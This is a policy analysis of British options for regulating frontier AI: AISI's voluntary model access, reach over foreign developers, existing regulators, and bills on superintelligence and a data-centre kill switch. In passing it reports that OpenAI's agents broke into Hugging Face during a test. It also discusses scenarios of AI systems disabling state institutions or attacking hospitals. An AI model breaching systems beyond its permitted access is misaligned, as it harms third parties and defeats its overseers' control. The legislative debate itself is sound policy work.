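In July, Narayan came close to saying that fear of losing access was a reason not to pass a law. He described AISI's access as a "very tenuous ability" that Britain had kept through "capability, not statute", and said ministers had to consider that when judging any switch to another mechanism. Developers that resented a legal duty might hand over only what the statute listed and stop offering extras, such as models without their filters or regular conversations between researchers, which could make AISI's tests less useful.

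The fear of losing access to models is in one respect more reasonable than the fear of losing investment. A developer that wants to punish Britain by moving its researchers has to pay for the move and may lose some of them, but it can stop sending models to AISI with almost no expense or disruption. That makes the threat easier to carry out, and ministers can take it into account even if no developer makes it openly.

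But developers who walked away would lose AISI's free expert advice and its approval, which means more to the public than a company's own. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told the Bloomberg columnist that AISI "would be a good candidate" to evaluate companies from the inside. Companies asking for outside evaluators would find it awkward to leave this one just because Parliament had put it on a legal footing.

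The timing also makes it hard to attribute the whole delay to concern for developers' goodwill. The institute already depended on voluntary access in July 2024, when Kyle promised a frontier law, and ministers evidently did not think then that legislation would put that access at risk. In May of that year the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* had argued that the voluntary approach was failing to show that AI systems were safe, and had therefore called for statutory powers. A year later ministers were evasive about such powers. Asked whether AISI would get them, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems. Asked in October 2025 to assess how mandatory testing would affect the risk to the public, Narayan described the voluntary tests. Neither minister mentioned a danger to AISI's access, so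 Narayan's evidence the following July is the clearest sign that it had become a consideration.

He had defended voluntary access by its results, but his argument weakened that autumn when, within two months, AISI missed an important model. Ministers could draw the opposite lesson, that Britain's access was now so fragile that a quarrel over legislation might end it. They do not seem to have settled on either view. After the hearing on 13 October, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee quoted Byrne as saying that senior officials had admitted the government had still not decided how or when to act.

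Since then Britain has also come to depend on developers' cooperation for its foreign policy. In November Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street. His plan for the G20 relies on AISI being the tester that other governments trust. If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped sharing its models during Britain's presidency in 2027, ministers would lose much of what they can offer the other members. That gives them another reason to avoid a fight with either company before the Manchester summit.

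## Whether a British law could bind developers based abroad

Most of the strongest models come from companies headquartered in the United States or China, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". In September 2026, ministers rejected a proposed power to shut down dangerous AI systems. A government spokesperson said blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026).

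The MPs' phrase goes too far, and their own plan for a regulator assumes that Britain can reach these companies. Parliament can legislate on conduct anywhere in the world. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings gave the example of a ban on smoking in the streets of Paris. British police could not arrest a smoker there, but they could arrest him when he arrived at Dover. Britain could likewise enforce a frontier AI law against a foreign developer only through something the company has in the country or wants from it, such as customers, staff, computers, government contracts or public investment.

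### Customers in Britain

A market rule would bind any developer that supplies people in Britain, wherever it trains its models. Britain has long treated films this way. Lord Taylor of Warwick, who was vice-president of the British Board of Film Classification for ten years, told peers in June that the board had regulated films and videos "from all over the world", according to Hansard. Shops in Britain generally cannot sell a film on disc until the board has classified it, so the board needs no authority over a studio in California.

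A frontier law could likewise forbid a developer to sell access to a new model in Britain until AISI had tested it. If the developer broke the law, a regulator could fine it and ask a British court to seize its assets in Britain. American courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines, so a company with no British assets could ignore the penalty. The regulator would then have to shut the company out of the British market by asking a court to order internet providers, app stores and payment companies to stop serving it.

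A fine therefore works only if the developer would lose less by paying it than by leaving Britain. For a developer that expects to make £1 billion in profit from British customers over the next few years and has £100 million in London bank accounts, the limit is £1.1 billion. A company with a big London laboratory has more to lose than one that only sells subscriptions, so attracting developers would make a British market rule easier to enforce. Narayan's argument that hosting companies gives Britain influence would be stronger if ministers also had a law to enforce.

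A rule about models on sale would miss those that a company keeps for its own use, including any it uses to build new models. Parliament could narrow this gap by putting duties on the company instead of the model. Any developer that sells in Britain might then have to report serious incidents anywhere in its business. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report that its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. British inspectors could not enter a Californian laboratory to check the report, but a company that hid an incident would risk losing its British sales.

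Open-weight models are harder to control. The Commons committee noted that Chinese developers are releasing more of them and that they are cheap and easy to adopt. Once a model is online, a British user can download it from a foreign site and run it without the developer's help. The law could still bind British cloud companies that offer the model and penalise a developer such as Meta that has other business in the country, but it could not recall the copies.

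### Staff and computers in Britain

A British law is easiest to enforce against people and property in Britain. Inspectors can enter a London office, and a court can order a data centre to stop a computing job or punish a manager who lives in the country. A rule based on where work is done could also cover research long before there is anything to sell. It would affect Google DeepMind and the London teams of OpenAI and Anthropic most.

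AI work rarely happens in one place. Researchers in London may report to a manager in San Francisco and design a training run that uses chips in Texas. A law that covered only training runs on chips in Britain would miss most of what London's researchers do. Extending it to any work with a British contribution would cover far more, but would give companies a reason to hire researchers elsewhere.

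Parliament could instead require the owners of British data centres to find out which customers are renting large amounts of computing power and what they are using it for. That would reveal a foreign developer training a model in Britain, but the developer could avoid this by renting chips in another country.

### Public contracts and public investment

Without a new law, the government could use its contracts for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to require these companies to give AISI new models before release and to report incidents. If a company broke these terms, the government could end the contract or claim damages. But a company that did not want government work would have no such duties, and a department that had built a public service around one model would be reluctant to cancel the contract.

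Ministers are also seeking more control over what other organisations buy. Lord Holmes said government amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would set up a "high-risk vendor regime" alongside the power to vet technology contracts, according to Mondaq. These rules would bind the British buyer, so ministers would not need to pursue the foreign seller. They could use such powers to promote safety testing only if the law let them treat an untested model as a security risk.

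Conditions on public investment would reach fewer frontier developers. The Sovereign AI Unit could require safety tests in return for money or computing time, but mostly from start-ups that do not build frontier models. Growth zones offer more leverage because data centres need electricity and planning approval. The government could limit its help to operators that agree to keep customer records or install shutdown equipment. It would have to set these terms before construction, since it has much less to withhold once a site is running.

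The National Security and Investment Act 2021 already lets ministers block or set conditions on takeovers of companies in sensitive fields, including AI. Parliament passed it seven years after Google bought DeepMind.

### How two existing laws have worked

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires websites and apps to deal with illegal content and protect children. It applies to services that have many British users or target them, wherever the owner is based. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also make other companies in the same group liable, which matters when the parent is in California but a London subsidiary holds the property. As a last resort, Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a service's payments and advertising or block access to it.

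Large companies that wanted to keep their British users mostly complied. Reddit and X began checking ages when the rules on children took effect in July 2025. Some smaller American sites refused. Gab, a social network, blocked British visitors. The message board 4chan ignored Ofcom's requests for information, and Ofcom fined it £20,000 that October. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington.

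The act has also affected a frontier developer, xAI. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X, which xAI owns, after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to create sexualised images of real people. X restricted the feature within days, but regulators in several other countries were also pressing it at the time, so the change cannot be attributed to Ofcom alone.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are more like Reddit than 4chan, because they sell to British companies and public bodies and employ people in London. A Chinese developer that gives its model away and has no British office is more like 4chan.

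The digital markets regime covers far fewer companies. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can set rules for a company with entrenched market power in a digital activity linked to Britain. The company must also have a turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in Britain. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google for its search service, and Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. It can fine them up to 10% of worldwide turnover. A frontier law could use the same method, naming the few companies it covers and excluding start-ups.

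Google's worldwide changes for publishers in June 2026 followed the Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) rules on search. But ministers can weaken a regulator without changing its legal powers. In January 2025, while pushing regulators to do more for growth, they replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon in Britain. In June 2026, Lord Black accused the government of trying to "rip the guts out of the CMA" and wanted ministers to direct it to encourage more competition. A regulator of frontier AI could face the same pressure, so a law would not end the conflict between attracting companies and controlling them.

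### Washington's objections

In a February 2025 memorandum, Donald Trump told officials to consider tariffs against countries whose taxes and rules burden American technology companies. He also ordered them to examine whether British or EU practices restricted free speech through those companies' products. In August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports over digital taxes and digital market rules. That month Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, warned American companies that they might break American law if they censored Americans or weakened Americans' privacy to satisfy the Online Safety Act.

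Britain kept both laws despite American objections, and its competition authority went on to impose rules on Google. The objections may still have made ministers less willing to pass new laws.

Early in 2025 the Home Office reportedly ordered Apple to provide a way into its users' encrypted backups, a demand that could affect customers outside Britain. Apple instead withdrew the encryption feature from British customers. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had dropped the demand, which she said would have given access to Americans' data.

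A frontier law that required test results before a British launch would be more like the rules on age checks. Washington would have more reason to object to a law that forced a developer to train its models differently for everyone. The United States could also hurt Britain more over AI than over social media, because British companies and AISI depend on American models.

### A flexible regulator or the committee's ten gaps

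In *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a "flexible, principles-based regulator" to oversee how companies develop the most advanced AI models as well as how people use them. Under this kind of law, Parliament sets broad aims and the regulator works out the detail, so the regulator can change a test or threshold as models improve. They proposed separate measures for AI tools that could help design dangerous biological agents.

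Britain has less direct influence over the industry than the United States and less power to shape markets than the EU. A British regulator could examine work in London directly, but it would need a rule on British sales to get evidence about training in California. Flexible rules would also leave developers less certain about what the regulator might ask for next year, and uncertainty was one likely reason why they delayed models in the EU.

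The Commons committee made more detailed demands and listed ten gaps. It found that Britain has not defined unacceptable harms, has no legal power to obtain models and has no independent checks on safety claims. Developers do not have to provide safety evidence before release or report incidents. The committee also found gaps in control over training and internal use, in powers to stop a dangerous system, and in safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse. Routes to compensation are weak, and whistleblowers are poorly protected.

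Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, and a separate regulator, which could pause training or block a release, would enforce those limits. Developers of high-risk systems that the government designates would have to prove their safety claims, give independent evaluators meaningful access and face a new assessment after any major change to a system, according to SCL.

Some of these powers could reach further abroad than others. A ban on releasing a model in Britain would work against any company that wanted British customers. An order to pause training would be easy to enforce in London, but in California it would depend on the company's fear of losing British sales, and the American government might tell the company not to comply. Protecting whistleblowers could be surprisingly useful, because employees in London may know about work in foreign laboratories that British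 inspectors cannot visit.

The regulator could not stop people from sharing an open-weight model that is already public. The committee therefore also wants to criminalise the misuse of AI, so that police could prosecute someone in Britain who used a copied model to cause harm. That would deter some people but do little against an attacker overseas. The MPs also wrote that negotiating an international convention must not delay safeguards at home.

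### Lord Holmes's bill

Holmes wants a law that covers the whole economy. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) records its first reading in the Lords on 4 March 2025 and no later stage. A private member's bill, which a backbencher proposes without government sponsorship, normally fails if it has not passed by the end of the session.

His bill proposed a single AI authority. It would require businesses that develop, deploy or use AI to appoint a responsible officer, and customers would receive clear warnings and labels. In June 2026 he told peers that principles such as transparency and accountability should have a legal basis, and that labelling should also address the use of creators' work.

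This would most affect companies using AI in Britain, such as employers that reject job applicants by algorithm without telling them. A foreign developer might have to give its British customers more information. But the bill was not designed for deciding whether a frontier model is too dangerous to train or release, and it would do little about a model that never reached a British business.

Other peers proposed smaller changes in the same debate. Lord Harper, a Conservative, wanted a short law that would make existing regulators follow common principles, without creating a new regulator. Lord Tarassenko wanted an independent AISI to advise on whether Britain should ban AI systems that other AI systems had designed. Ministers could carry out the advice using "Henry VIII powers", which let them change acts of Parliament by regulation. A ban on sales could apply to a foreign developer, but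 it would not cover research the developer kept to itself.

### Alex Sobel's superintelligence bill

Sobel's proposal is the strictest. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, and he introduced it in September 2026 (Mondaq, 2026). ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban any system that could seriously damage national security by making the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police ineffective.

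Nobody has built such a system, so the rules on earlier steps would matter more at first. A developer could commit an offence by recklessly risking the creation of superintelligence. Courts would presume a substantial risk if the developer's work had materially improved a model's ability to attack computer systems, manipulate people, obtain money or develop dangerous technology on its own. The draft would also ban AI research in which the AI shapes the goals or methods, unless a person approves each main stage in advance. People who broke these bans could go to prison for life, and companies could have to pay £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

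Ministers would keep a register of important suppliers of computing power in Britain, who would have to record which customers used it and why. Ministers could also send inspectors, suspend dangerous activities and issue emergency directions for up to six months at a time.

The draft applies only if a substantial part of the work, including its technical or organisational steps, happens in Britain. A manager in California could commit an offence by directing work in London, and a run that London researchers organised on American chips might also count. But the ban on operating superintelligence might not cover a system on American servers, even if it had British users. To deal with foreign developers, ministers would have to seek a worldwide ban, convene ministerial meetings twice a year and plan in case someone abroad builds superintelligence.

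More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government called it the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers were still considering narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Sobel described the bill as a way to make the government face the threat, and wanted AI regulation to be part of Britain's G20 presidency.

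Parliament had scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to get much further without government support. MPs probably did not debate it that day, since Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, called for binding rules on the most powerful systems in that debate.

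### The kill switch

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* called the shutdown power in Sobel's earlier amendment to the cyber bill a "last resort" for security and operational emergencies. Ministers would have had to give operators as much notice as possible. Operators would have had to reduce the risk and start monitoring for incidents before reopening, according to Computer Weekly.

The power would have applied to the data centre's operator, which is easy to find and cannot move its building. It could have stopped an AI system that was attacking hospitals from a British site, but not the same system running in Virginia or on thousands of private computers. The government was right about that limit, but its objection is no argument against a power to deal with dangers inside Britain. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, argued that a country is not sovereign over AI if it "can't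 pull the plug" on its own soil.

Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supported emergency powers but thought they solved only half the problem, because foreign suppliers could also cut Britain off. ITPro reported that 74% of respondents to a survey by the technology company Proton worried about losing access to services. Anthropic withdrew two models in June on American orders, which showed that the worry was reasonable.

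### Which designs put investment at risk

The proposals differ greatly in whether a developer could escape a costly duty by leaving Britain.

| Proposal | Could a developer avoid it by moving work abroad? | Risk to frontier investment |
|---|---|---|
| Principles-based regulator | Only if the duties depend on where the work happens | Low for duties tied to sales, higher for duties tied to research |
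| Commons committee's regulator | Not the rules on release, but probably the power to pause training | Low for release rules, moderate for training powers |
| Lord Holmes's bill | No, where the duties apply to British business or customers | Low |
| Sobel's bill | Yes, by moving all the relevant work | High |
| Kill switch | Yes, by using foreign data centres | Low for laboratories, moderate for data centres |

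Sobel's bill could drive the research it targets out of Britain without stopping it. A company that expects its models to become better at cyberattacks would have to consider whether staff in London risked life sentences, while colleagues in San Francisco could do the same work legally. Supporters may reasonably accept losing this research, since they consider it intolerably dangerous. But the ban would make Britain safer only if other countries joined it or the companies abandoned the work.

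The kill switch would do much less harm, because laboratories in London could carry on and developers could run their models elsewhere during a shutdown. Banks that lend for data centres might worry about a minister closing one, though the right to go to the High Court would offer some protection. Expensive electricity and slow grid connections would probably still matter more to them.

The committee could reduce the risk from its proposal by tying most duties to sales in Britain, so that developers could not avoid them by moving researchers abroad. The power to pause training would still affect laboratories in Britain more than those abroad. Ministers could limit that power to experiments that pose an immediate danger, and let developers reuse evidence they had prepared for the EU or California.

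This would protect investment better than it would protect Britain from American retaliation. Ministers could better defend against retaliation by asking for tests similar to those the United States already wanted. Baroness Alexander told peers in June that Trump had just ordered companies to submit new frontier models for review. Taylor described the same scheme as voluntary and wanted Britain to make its own version compulsory. A British test before a British launch would be hard to portray as hostile to American industry, but it would still conflict with the US government's wish to test the models first.
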